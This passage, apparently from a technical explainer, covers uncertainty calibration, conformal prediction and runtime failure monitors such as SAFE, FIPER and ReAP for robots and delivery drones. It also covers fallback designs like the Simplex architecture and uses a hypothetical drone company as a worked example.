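Keller and colleagues tested a faster substitute that needs only one network. It compares the network's internal representation of a scene with those of its training scenes and returns a value near 1 if none are similar. In a simulated robot benchmark, this score ranked tasks by failure rate about as well as a two-network ensemble did and took as little as a fiftieth of the time to compute. However, the score measures unfamiliarity, and a robot can succeed in an unfamiliar scene or fail in a familiar one.

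### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Monte Carlo dropout also switches off random units during operation. The system runs the same picture through the network perhaps ten times, takes the average of the outputs as its answer and treats their spread as a measure of uncertainty.

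Monte Carlo dropout requires engineers to train only one network, and many networks already include dropout, but each repeated pass takes time. In Landgraf and colleagues' test, ten passes took 656 milliseconds per picture. A drone descending at 2 metres per second would drop 1.3 metres in that time, and its computer would probably be slower than the data-centre chip used in the test. The calibration error also rose, from 0.95 to 1.30 percent. Beemelmanns and colleagues found no improvement from dropout either. Because the passes all use variations of one trained network, they may differ too little to reveal what it never learned.

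### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not correct the model's probabilities. It uses held-out data to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. In the basic "split" version, engineers set aside *n* labelled examples and give each a score that is higher when the model's output fits the true label worse. They choose a target error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score in position

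*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In operation, the system keeps every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. It may keep several answers, which indicates that it cannot decide between them.

Suppose the drone company sets aside 99 sites that turned out to be unsafe. Each site's score is the classifier's confidence that the site is safe, since the worst mistake is high confidence in an unsafe site. With a target error rate of 10 percent, *k* = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The drone rules out "unsafe" only when its confidence exceeds that threshold. If a new unsafe site comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among the old scores. Ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the drone wrongly clears such a site at most 10 percent of the time.

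This reasoning holds for any classifier, though a bad one leaves more sites undecided. Even the drone company's classifier would leave many undecided, because a fifth of its unsafe sites are in group A. To clear at most a tenth of the unsafe sites, the threshold has to fall among group A's confidence figures, which leaves part of group A and all 2,000 approaches in groups B and C undecided. Stricter targets also need more data. A target of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 unsafe examples, about five months' worth.

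The guarantee covers the average error rate across cases, not the chance of error at a particular site. If the company had calibrated on all sites, a drone that always answered "safe" would have missed every unsafe site and still met the 10 percent target, because 98 percent of sites are safe. Calibrating on unsafe sites alone prevents this, but the errors can still concentrate on one hazard. Washing lines account for 10 of the 200 unsafe sites each month, so the drone could miss all 10 and still meet the target if it caught nearly all the other unsafe sites. A separate threshold for washing lines would help, though the company would need about ten months to collect 99 examples.

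The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out examples, so the true error rate for any one set can be above or below the target. With 99 examples, it is typically within about 3 percentage points. For robots that act over many steps, researchers have developed versions of the method whose thresholds change during a run.

### When conditions change

All of these corrections rely on past data. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues showed that calibration gets worse as test data move away from the training data, and that a correction fitted on the old data may not work on the new data. Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If wet leaves hide more hazards in autumn, the score of a new unsafe site is no longer equally likely to fall at any rank among the summer scores. The drone may then clear 25 percent of unsafe sites instead of 10 percent, and its operators could not detect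 this from the formula.

The figures can also worsen without any change in the classifier. Suppose the company expands into a town with small, cluttered gardens, and monthly approaches become 5,000 in group A, 2,000 in group B and 3,000 in group C. If each group's error rate stays the same, the number of unsafe sites rises from 200 to 565 and the ECE rises from 0.0085 to 0.03.

Landgraf and colleagues tested their street-scene networks in synthetic rain and fog. They tried dropout, the shared ensemble and *test-time augmentation*, which averages a network's outputs for flipped and rescaled copies of an image.

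| Method | ECE in clear weather (%) | ECE in rain (%) | ECE in fog (%) | Time per picture (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.95 | 5.09 | 3.09 | 59 |
| Test-time augmentation | 1.76 | 0.84 | 7.46 | 203 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.30 | 5.33 | 5.67 | 656 |
| Shared ensemble | 0.65 | 7.07 | 4.82 | 315 |

The shared ensemble was the best calibrated in clear weather and the worst of these four in rain. Test-time augmentation was the best in rain and the worst in fog. A company that chose its method using only clear-weather tests could easily pick one that is poorly calibrated in rain.

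Beemelmanns and colleagues added ten kinds of corruption to their driving data. With isotonic regression for each category, the camera system's calibration error rose from 3.0 to 7.4 percent, compared with 13.0 percent on the corrupted data without correction. Their paper describes corrected models as close to uncorrected ones under corruption, but its figures support this only for the camera system with a single correction for all categories. Their own method adjusts the correction according to how familiar each detected object looks to the network. It reduced the camera system's error under corruption only slightly, from 7.4 to 7.2 percent. It helped more when they fitted the correction in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the error fell from 5.1 to 3.6 percent.

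Better calibration does not restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which isotonic regression improved a detector's confidence figures in fog, but the detector still located objects less well. A drone with well-calibrated confidence figures would still have less information about the ground in fog, and the company would still have to decide whether it should fly.

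### Aircraft and drones

Some systems estimate a position instead of a category and express their uncertainty as a margin around it. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to find the four corners of a runway and give a standard deviation for each coordinate. On 1,261 validation pictures, the typical standard deviation was about one pixel. The margins were slightly too narrow, and the researchers calculated that widening them all by about 20 percent would correct this. They expect the margins to be reliable only on pictures for which the network generalises well. In one common type of failure, the network misidentified the far end of the runway and placed it 184 metres too close.

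Small drones sometimes use simpler signals. *Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that aligns itself with a ground robot. The software evaluates each predicted heading by how large the robot appears in the picture and how steady the recent predictions are. These signals are easy to compute and inspect, but they are not probabilities. To estimate the risk of error from them, engineers would have to record how often the headings were wrong at each level of size and steadiness.

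### Robots that carry out whole tasks

A vision-language-action model may make hundreds of small movements before anyone can tell whether the task succeeded. Some of these models choose each movement from a fixed set of options and assign a probability to every option. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen options before the first movement and used the result to estimate the chance of success. They tested 22 combinations of model and task set in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, with 500 runs for each.

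Calibration varied widely between models and tasks, but two corrections helped. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of an instruction, such as "grab the mug" for "pick up the coffee cup", reduced the calibration error by up to about 40 percent. Fitting a separate Platt correction for each type of movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper, in some cases reduced the error by almost 20 percent compared with using one correction for all movements.

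The confidence figures were most reliable about halfway through a task and often worsened towards the end. A robot that has already knocked over a bottle may still give its next arm movement a high probability. Conversely, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues describe a robot that learned from people who opened and closed their grippers at random. When it moves with an empty gripper, it may be very uncertain about the gripper's position, even though the position doesn't matter at that point. They trained a predictor to make its estimate of success at each moment agree with its estimate at the next, and its final estimate agree with the outcome. This gave better Brier scores than standard training on the same data. Averaging uncertainty over the whole run can also hide signs of failure, because uncertainty may spike only briefly as a failure begins (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Shifting Uncertainty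 to Critical Moments*).

In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) examined whether a model's confidence was lower in runs that failed. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, a useful confidence signal should be lower for the failed run well over half the time. The unmodified OpenVLA model's confidence was lower for the failed run only 45 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. Retraining on successful and failed runs raised this to 73 percent, but the robot then completed an average of 55 of 100 test tasks, down from 58. A small separate predictor that left the model unchanged reached 64 percent, and the test was too small to show that retraining gave a better signal than this predictor.

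*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu et al., 2026) shows how misleading ECE can be. A baseline that assigned every run the average success rate as its confidence had the lowest ECE of the methods compared in simulation, at 0.017, but it could not distinguish failures from successes. The paper's own method measures how closely a run resembles successful demonstrations at the same stage, then applies Platt scaling. Its ECE was higher, at 0.062, but when a failed run was paired with a successful one, it gave the failed run lower confidence 88 percent of the time.

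Huang and colleagues also tried the method in 151 runs on a real robot arm, where the average ECE was 0.10. It was 0.16 for folding towels, which the robot managed in 24 of 48 attempts. These figures are rough because each task had only about 50 runs. When they changed the lighting, camera position or layout in simulation, they refitted the Platt scaling for each altered benchmark, using runs whose outcomes they already knew. A company moving its robots to a new site would have to collect such outcomes before relying on the confidence figures there.

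## Detecting failures while the system runs

The drone company can use well-calibrated confidence figures to predict how many landings in a thousand will go wrong, but not which ones, so it also needs a runtime monitor to signal a likely failure during each landing. Most monitors reduce their measurements to a score, update it several times a second and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

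### What a monitor can watch

The signal a monitor uses largely decides which failures it can detect. The drone examples in this table are invented.

| What the monitor compares | Failure it could catch | Failure it could miss | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors that should agree | Lidar reports the ground while air pressure indicates 60 metres | Rain that misleads both sensors | Very low |
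| The present input and the training data | The first snow of winter | A washing line over an ordinary lawn | Usually low |
| The present plan and the one before it | A path that keeps switching from one side of a tree to the other | A steady descent into a pond | Low for one plan, high for many |
| The model's internal features and those from past failures | A state that resembles earlier botched landings | A kind of failure missing from the examples | Very low |
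| Camera pictures and the task, as judged by a second model | A parcel still hanging from the drone after "delivery" | Anything too fast or too small for the second model | Often high |

### Sensors that should agree

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, citing US National Transportation Safety Board records, that the drones' lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses, had given false altitude readings in rain. The flight software registered a landing and cut the motors while the drones were roughly 60 metres up. The MK30 lacked the metal switches that an earlier model had underneath to confirm contact with the ground, so the software could not check the lidar readings against them. Amazon disputed that removing the switches had caused the crashes.

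A second lidar might not have helped, because the same rain would have fallen in front of both. A sensor is best paired with one that fails for different reasons. A barometer measures the last half metre of a descent poorly, but it can easily distinguish a height of 60 metres from zero.

Cars that rely mainly on cameras have fewer other sensors to check the images against, so their software has to judge from the images themselves whether visibility is too poor. Tesla's driver-assistance feature, Full Self-Driving, includes a monitor for this purpose. The US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA was concerned that the monitor had failed to detect the poor visibility, or had warned the driver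 only just before the crash.

Tesla tells owners that drivers must pay attention at all times while using the feature, and its manuals warn that glare and bad weather can impair the cameras. This presents the driver as the safeguard, but a driver who gets the warning a second before impact has no more time to react than the drone supervisor had with the washing line. NHTSA uses an engineering analysis to gather evidence for a possible recall, and opening one does not mean that the agency has found a defect.

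### Unfamiliar scenes and unsteady plans

An out-of-distribution monitor measures how far the current input is from the training data or from past successful runs. It needs no examples of failure, which helps when failures are expensive. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced the best-known monitor for general-purpose robots, argues that these robots constantly meet new tasks, so a monitor that treats every new task as a failure would be of little use.

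Tests support the objection. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such monitor, based on a standard statistical distance, on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Its balanced accuracy was 67 percent on tasks from which it had examples and 51 percent on new ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 50 percent.

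Consistency monitors check whether a robot's successive plans agree. Many robot models plan a short "chunk" of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so successive chunks overlap in time. During a smooth run, the overlapping parts should roughly agree. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor built on this idea. A robot may have several good options, such as moving past a cup on the left or the right, so a part of Sentinel called STAC draws many possible chunks at each moment and compares the whole spread with the previous one.

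A robot can also move smoothly and still fail its task, for instance by placing a cup on the wrong shelf. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that uses the camera images to assess whether the task is progressing. The two detectors together caught 18 percent more failures than either did alone.

Later researchers found that STAC is slow and detects failures inconsistently. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured 224 milliseconds per check, compared with 67 for the robot model alone. A version that draws only one chunk is fast enough for a real arm, but it did worse than chance in the real-robot tests in *SAFE*. Given a failed run and a successful one, it scored the failed run higher only 45 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 38 percent on new ones.

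The way robots fail may explain this. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) describes failed runs of three models in simulation. π0 often repeated the same unsuccessful grasp, so its successive plans agreed well even though it made no progress. A related model, π0-FAST, tended to swing its arm about, and OpenVLA tended to freeze. A monitor that looks for erratic movement is better suited to π0-FAST's failures than to those of the other two.

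Evidence from simulated flights links erratic decisions by drones to danger. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (2025), Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues examined more than 5,000 simulated flights of PX4, an open-source autopilot, through deliberately difficult obstacle courses. They treated inconsistent or erratic control signals as a sign of uncertainty. Up to 89 percent of the unsafe states showed marked uncertainty, and up to 74 percent of the uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state.

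They then trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal signals and rebuilds abnormal ones poorly. It detected uncertain behaviour with up to 96 percent precision (the share of alarms that were right) and caught up to 93 percent of the cases. Predicting unsafe flight was harder. Precision was at best 74 percent and the share of cases caught at best 87 percent, though some warnings came as much as 50 seconds ahead. These are the best figures, from flights designed to cause trouble. On ordinary deliveries, where danger is rare, a smaller share of the alarms would be right.

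### A second model as judge

A vision-language model can recognise failures that nobody has listed, because it has learned roughly what a finished task looks like, but it is also large. Park and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge, frame by frame, whether OpenVLA was succeeding, and counted a run as failed if the model judged any frame a failure. Its balanced accuracy was 71 percent, and each judgement took 2.3 seconds. A small network that takes OpenVLA's internal features as input reached 84 percent and needed only a thousandth of a second. A drone descending from its pause at 6 metres would hit the washing line before the vision-language model had produced a result.

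The comparison put the judge at a disadvantage, because one misjudged frame was enough to mark a successful run as a failure, and the model had no special training. Liu and colleagues also tested a second model, RoboMeter, which had learned from a large collection of robot runs to estimate how far a task has progressed, and they trained this one further on their own data. With OpenVLA, it reached a balanced accuracy of 74 percent, the same as their own camera-based detector, but it took 109 milliseconds while the detector took 10. A slow judge could still be useful for checks that can wait a few seconds, such as whether a parcel has arrived.

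### SAFE, step by step

SAFE monitors the internal features of a vision-language-action model for signs of failure. The paper plots these features for π0-FAST during simulated tasks and finds that failing runs drifted into the same "failure zone", whatever the task. In one example, the features looked normal until the robot dropped a pot, and then moved into this zone.

To build the monitor, engineers let the robot attempt a range of tasks, then label each run as a success or a failure. They do not have to mark when a failure began. For each moment *t* in a run, they take the numbers from the model's last layer, just before the model converts them into a movement, and combine them into one list, *e*(*t*).

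A small network *g*, with only two layers, turns each list into a single number. In the simpler version of SAFE, a function σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1, and the failure score is the running total:

*s*(*t*) = σ(*g*(*e*(1))) + σ(*g*(*e*(2))) + … + σ(*g*(*e*(*t*)))

Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. Another version replaces the running total with an LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier moments. Both versions take less than a millisecond per step.

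The last step is to set a threshold. The score is a running total that rises even in a good run, so a fixed limit would be too lax early on or too strict later. Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. A monitor with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm at each of 20 checks would wrongly flag 18 percent of good runs.

SAFE therefore applies conformal prediction to whole runs. Engineers take successful runs that they did not use for training. From some of them they compute the average score at each moment and its usual spread. For each of the others they find the point where the score rose furthest above the average, measured in spreads. They rank these peaks and choose the one that only a share α of good runs should exceed. The alarm sounds when

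*s*(*t*) > μ(*t*) + *h*(*t*)

where μ(*t*) is the average score and *h*(*t*) is the chosen peak multiplied by the spread at that moment. Suppose the chosen peak is 2.5 spreads. If good runs average 3 after four seconds with a spread of 0.8, the threshold is 5. If they average 6 after ten seconds with a spread of 1.2, it is 9. A score of 7 would raise an alarm at four seconds but would be unremarkable at ten.

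With α = 0.1, at most 10 percent of successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point, provided new runs resemble the old ones. The formula does not determine the share of failures the monitor catches. The 10 percent limit also may not hold for new tasks, because their runs differ from the old ones. When *SAFE* applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones, the monitor raised more false alarms than α allowed in three of the five test settings.

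The real-robot test used π0-FAST on a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, with 13 tasks such as closing a drawer or putting a marker in a cup. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three tasks as new ones. SAFE scored a failed run higher than a successful one 87 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 64 percent on new ones. Guessing would score 50 percent on this measure, called ROC-AUC. In simulation, the average on new tasks was 78 percent, 4 points better than the best alternative. The paper suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

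In such tests, the simulator stops a successful run as soon as the robot finishes but lets a failed run continue to the time limit, so run length alone would perfectly separate failures from successes. The researchers removed this advantage by comparing runs over the same length of time. Other results for monitors that keep running totals should be checked for the same problem.

### FIPER: two signals without examples of failure

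*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the same year as SAFE and presents FIPER, a monitor that needs only successful runs. FIPER combines an out-of-distribution score with a measure of indecision and raises an alarm only when both are high.

FIPER computes the first score with two networks. One has random, fixed weights, and the other is trained to copy its output on pictures from successful runs. The copy is poor on unfamiliar pictures, so the gap between the two outputs measures unfamiliarity. For the second score, FIPER samples many possible plans from the robot's model and computes their *entropy*, which is low when the plans fall into a few clear groups and high when they scatter. A robot that could pass a cup on either side has low entropy because its plans form two clear groups, even though the plans are far apart.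 FIPER adds up each score over a short recent window, so one odd picture is unlikely to trigger it.

The tests covered three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair with a mobile robot). For the real tasks, 10 successful runs were enough to set up the monitor. Balanced accuracy was 85 percent for the pretzel, 96 percent for the chair, and 78 percent on average over all five tasks. On average, the monitor raised the alarm for detected failures 30 percent of the way through the maximum run time.

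That average comes from a threshold without the conformal guarantee. With a guaranteed threshold like SAFE's, accuracy was the same but the alarm came at 47 percent of the run time. FIPER also has to sample many plans, and each check took 225 milliseconds when Liu and colleagues timed it with a larger robot model.

### FailureSpot and Hide-and-Seek: when the failure begins

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as part of the failure. If a robot carries a carrot well for ten seconds and then drops it beside the bowl, the monitor learns to count those ten seconds as failure too. Two groups tried to correct this in 2026.

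For FailureSpot, people went through simulated runs frame by frame and marked where the robot first went wrong. This is slow, so Ma and colleagues first trained the monitor on rough automatic labels based on how large the planned movements were and how well successive plans agreed. They then used human labels only for the runs where the monitor's predictions were least certain, about 15 percent of the runs from the familiar tasks.

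With π0, FailureSpot's ROC-AUC for whole runs on new tasks was 82 percent, compared with 68 percent for SAFE. With OpenVLA, neither version of FailureSpot beat its SAFE counterpart on new tasks, and the simpler version did no better than chance. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so there are no overlapping plans to compare.

Park and colleagues trained a monitor without human labels marking which moments were bad. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise in the failed run's score, treats that as the start of the failure, and pushes the scores after it above the scores before it.

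They tested it on a real xArm 6 robot with two sets of tasks, one involving cubes and the other a kitchen. Balanced accuracy on new tasks was 91 percent for the cubes and 97 percent for the kitchen, compared with 80 and 88 percent for the simpler version of SAFE. These are the best real-robot results for new tasks among the monitors discussed here, though the new tasks belonged to the same two sets as the old ones.

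### SAFECAST: practising with clutter

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) keeps SAFE's design but adds runs with distracting objects, cluttered backgrounds and reworded instructions to the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. For the drone company, this would mean recording landings with garden furniture, long shadows and parked bicycles before relying on the monitor in a new town.

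On a real Franka arm facing new objects, new tasks and changed lighting, the added runs raised the separation score from 0.55 to 0.67 with π0-FAST and from 0.26 to 0.38 with π0. This score comes from the alarms at a series of thresholds, so it can't be compared with the ROC-AUC of the other papers.

They also report F1, which combines precision with the share of failures caught. With π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, but a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. That score is high because most of the runs failed, but the comparison still means that SAFECAST was missing many failures. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

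The method can prepare a monitor only for changes that someone thought to include. The researchers say it does not restore the conformal guarantee when conditions change in other ways.

### ReAP: the consequences of the next movement

The monitors described so far react to the present scene or to the robot model's present state. ReAP also estimates where the proposed movement will lead. One network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns camera images into a compact description and a risk score. A second network uses that description and the planned movements to predict the description of the scene a few steps later. ReAP rates the current and predicted scenes in the same way and raises an alarm if either risk is too high. On the drone, it could reject a descent path while the image from 6 metres still looked harmless.

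Liu and colleagues checked whether the second network used the plan by swapping each plan for one from another run of the same task. Balanced accuracy fell from 76 to 67 percent. They also ran ReAP on a real two-armed robot, recording the alarms without stopping the robot. In 40 test runs per task, balanced accuracy was 71 percent for folding cloth, 90 percent for stacking plates and 80 percent for picking up cubes. The prediction added 14 milliseconds to the robot model's computing time.

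ReAP uses only pictures and planned movements, so engineers can move it to another robot model. A version trained on OpenVLA reached 82 percent on π0, compared with 87 percent for one trained on π0 itself. The loss was larger in the opposite direction, where a version trained on π0 reached 68 percent on OpenVLA, compared with 77 percent for one trained on OpenVLA. Being able to move the monitor matters to a company that retrains its classifier every few months. Retraining can change the classifier's internal features, so a monitor that reads them may have to be retrained each time.

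### How well the monitors handle new tasks

Guessing scores 50 percent on both measures in this table, but the measures are not interchangeable. The FailureSpot rows show the simpler of its two versions.

| Monitor | Robot model and setting | Measure | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | π0-FAST, real arm | ROC-AUC | 87 | 64 |
| FailureSpot | π0, simulation | ROC-AUC | 86 | 82 |
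| FailureSpot | OpenVLA, simulation | ROC-AUC | 51 | 50 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, real arm, cubes | Balanced accuracy | 97 | 91 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, real arm, kitchen | Balanced accuracy | 97 | 97 |
| Hide-and-Seek | π0.5, simulation | Balanced accuracy | 86 | 71 |
| ReAP | OpenVLA, simulation | Balanced accuracy | 77 | 68 |

The ReAP figures come from separate experiments. For the new tasks, the researchers set the threshold using successful runs of those same tasks. Even with this help, ReAP's lead over SAFE was about 2 points, well within the variation between repeated trials. The table omits FIPER because its researchers changed the objects and starting positions but not the tasks.

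Results also depend heavily on the test. With OpenVLA in the LIBERO-10 simulation, the simpler version of SAFE had a ROC-AUC of 73 percent in the *SAFE* paper and 55 percent in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, both measured on tasks held back from the monitor's training. The monitor was trained on seven of the ten tasks in the first test but only three in the second, which may account for part of the gap. A company choosing a monitor would do better to test two or three on its own flights than to pick the one with the highest published figure.

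### Early warning and false alarms

Lowering the threshold lets weaker signs of failure trigger an alarm, so alarms come sooner, but it also flags more successful runs, since these contain weak signs too. In tests by Römer and colleagues, FIPER caught 91 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 35 percent of successful runs at the threshold that gave the best results. When either of its two signals could trigger the alarm alone, it caught essentially all the failures, almost at the start of the run, but also flagged 95 percent of successful runs.

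*SAFE* reports that in one simulated setting, its monitor predicted 40 percent of the failures after the first time step. An alarm that early may have little to do with anything the robot has done. The monitor probably detected a difficult scene or instruction. Such an alarm is useful for deciding whether to start, but it does not show that a fault has occurred.

How engineers label the training runs also affects the trade-off between accuracy and early warning. Liu and colleagues trained the same SAFE network with two kinds of label. When they marked every moment of a failed run as failure, balanced accuracy was 80 percent, but the average alarm came 93 percent of the way through the run, counting missed failures as alarms at the very end. When they used a label that rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the failed run, the average alarm came at 64 percent, but balanced accuracy fell to 69 percent.

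They also compared the time of each alarm with a vision-language model's estimate of when the failure began. ReAP caught about 61 of OpenVLA's 75 failures, and its alarms came before the estimated start by an average of 8 percent of the run, or about 43 of its 535 frames. FIPER caught about 51, and its alarms came nearly half a run after the estimated start. With π0, SAFE caught 51 of 60 failures and ReAP caught 47, but SAFE's alarms came slightly after the estimated start and ReAP's came slightly before. Another monitor, Diff-DAgger, gave the earliest alarms and caught 59 of the 60, but its balanced accuracy of 53 percent implies that it also flagged more than 90 percent of successful runs.

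How much warning the drone needs depends on how it will respond. Climbing away takes a second or two, but getting an answer from the supervisor may take most of a minute. The company could therefore set a low threshold for pausing the descent, which uses only a few seconds of battery, and a higher one for contacting the supervisor.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the company installs a monitor that catches 90 percent of unsafe sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. It catches 180 of the month's 200 unsafe sites and misses 20. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 safe sites. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27 percent, are real.

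In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of cases that are unsafe, *c* is the share of unsafe cases the monitor catches and *f* is the share of safe cases it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, *f* matters far more than *c*. A perfect *c* would raise the share of real alarms only from 27 to 29 percent. For half the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut *f* from 5 percent to about 1.8.

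This problem is hard to see in laboratory tests because the robots fail so often. In the real-robot test of SAFE, half of the runs were failures by design. With that mix, 95 percent of the alarms from the drone company's monitor would be real. FIPER caught 91 percent of failures and wrongly flagged 35 percent of successful runs. Those rates look acceptable when failures are common, but at the drone company they would produce about 3,600 alarms a month, of which 5 percent would be real.

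The company can move the threshold, but every setting has a cost. The figures for the high and low thresholds are invented.

| Threshold | Unsafe sites caught | Safe sites flagged | Alarms | Real alarms | Unsafe sites missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 140 (70%) | 98 (1%) | 238 | 59% | 60 |
| Middle | 180 (90%) | 490 (5%) | 670 | 27% | 20 |
| Low | 196 (98%) | 1,470 (15%) | 1,666 | 12% | 4 |

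Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 40 more unsafe sites, with about 10 extra false alarms for each. Moving on to the low threshold catches another 16, with about 61 extra false alarms for each. Whether that second move is worthwhile depends on the harm at those 16 sites. Sixty-one needless pauses are acceptable to avoid a washing line, but perhaps not to avoid a soggy lawn. The false alarms do more harm if they lead people to stop taking alarms seriously.

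Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms but also catches fewer failures. If each monitor caught 90 percent of unsafe sites and wrongly flagged 5 percent of safe ones, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag only about 25 safe sites and still catch 162 unsafe ones. But mistakes are seldom unrelated, because the same odd shadow can cause errors in both monitors. In one test by Liu and colleagues, ReAP's two parts wrongly flagged 14 and 13 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs. These mistakes coincided in six runs, compared with the two or three expected if they were unrelated. Requiring both parts to agree cut the false alarms from 21 to 6, but it also reduced the number of failures caught from 62 to 41 out of 75.

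The company already has another piece of evidence, the classifier's confidence. In the month described earlier, only 0.5 percent of the sites in group A, the most confident group, were unsafe, compared with 14 percent in group C. If the monitor performs equally well in both groups, about 8 percent of its alarms in group A are real, compared with 75 percent in group C. An alarm in group C therefore deserves a much stronger reaction. The company can't ignore the group A alarms, though, because they include 36 of the 180 unsafe sites that the monitor catches.

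## Choosing a response: continue, ask a person, or stop

When a monitor raises an alarm, the drone can continue with more caution, switch to a simpler controller, ask the remote supervisor, hand over control, or enter a minimal risk condition. Each response has its own requirements, and some responses may no longer be possible by the time the alarm sounds.

| Response | What the drone might do | What it needs | When it fails |
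|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with more caution | Descend at half speed and take more pictures | Battery, and a hazard that a closer look can reveal | The camera itself is faulty |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Climb straight up under a conventional autopilot | Enough height and motor power to recover | The alarm comes too late |
| Ask a remote person | Hover and send a picture with a question | A data link, a free supervisor and a safe way to wait | The picture does not show the hazard |
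| Hand over control | Let the supervisor fly it | A fast data link, a trained pilot and time to take over | The pilot needs longer than the drone can wait |
| Enter a minimal risk condition | Land in a surveyed field and switch off | A safe place within reach | The battery is too low to get there |

A drone can also use several of these responses in turn. It makes sense to pause the descent before asking a person, because a pause keeps the other responses available.

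### A simple controller behind a complex one

Under the aviation standard ASTM F3269, a simpler backup takes over when an unproven network is about to leave its safe bounds. Engineers call this approach runtime assurance, and its classic form is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be learned, normally runs the machine. A high-assurance controller serves as the backup and can keep the machine safe, but may be slow or clumsy. A decision module monitors the machine's state and the first controller's proposed actions, switches to the backup if those actions could lead to danger, and switches back when the machine is safe and stable.

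The design is useful because a learned system may meet situations its makers did not anticipate, even if it was tested and verified before release, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues. The backup and the network should also have different causes of failure, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends pairing different algorithms or sensors.

The switching rule has to leave the backup enough room to recover. Suppose the drone descends at speed *v*, the switch takes τ seconds and the backup can slow the drone at a rate *a*. Before it stops, the drone will fall by

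*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

A drone descending at 2 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, travels 1 metre before it starts braking and 1 metre while braking, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If a washing line hangs 2 metres above the grass, the decision module must switch before the drone descends to 4 metres. Each extra second of delay adds 2 metres. The limit for switching back should be higher, perhaps 6 metres, or the drone could switch repeatedly between its two controllers.

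The states from which a backup controller can recover form its *region of attraction*. The network can fly freely only inside the part of this region that engineers have certified, so a weak backup has to take over early and often. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that has several backups and works out during operation which of them can recover from the present situation. The design stayed safe under injected faults, and also when the main controller was a network trained by imitation.

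A decision module protects only against dangers it can measure. For example, limits on height and speed will not stop a drone from landing slowly in a pond. For dangers that are hard to specify, *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) proposes asking people to stop a trial run when it becomes unsafe. The method uses these stops to build a warning system that should catch a chosen share of future errors, and each warning triggers a backup mode.

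A response that is safe now can also cause trouble later. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most runtime checks test for collisions or impossible manoeuvres. The paper's framework also checks whether a command leaves enough of the vehicle's budget to finish the trip. A drone that abandons one doubtful garden landing after another may avoid every obstacle but run out of battery on the way home.

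### When stopping is dangerous

A drone in the air cannot simply stop. If it cuts its motors, it falls, as Amazon's two drones did in Oregon. Hovering uses battery and depends on a good estimate of position, and an immediate landing puts the drone down on whatever is underneath. A drone's minimal risk condition is therefore usually a landing at a place the company has surveyed, and the drone must keep enough battery to reach one.

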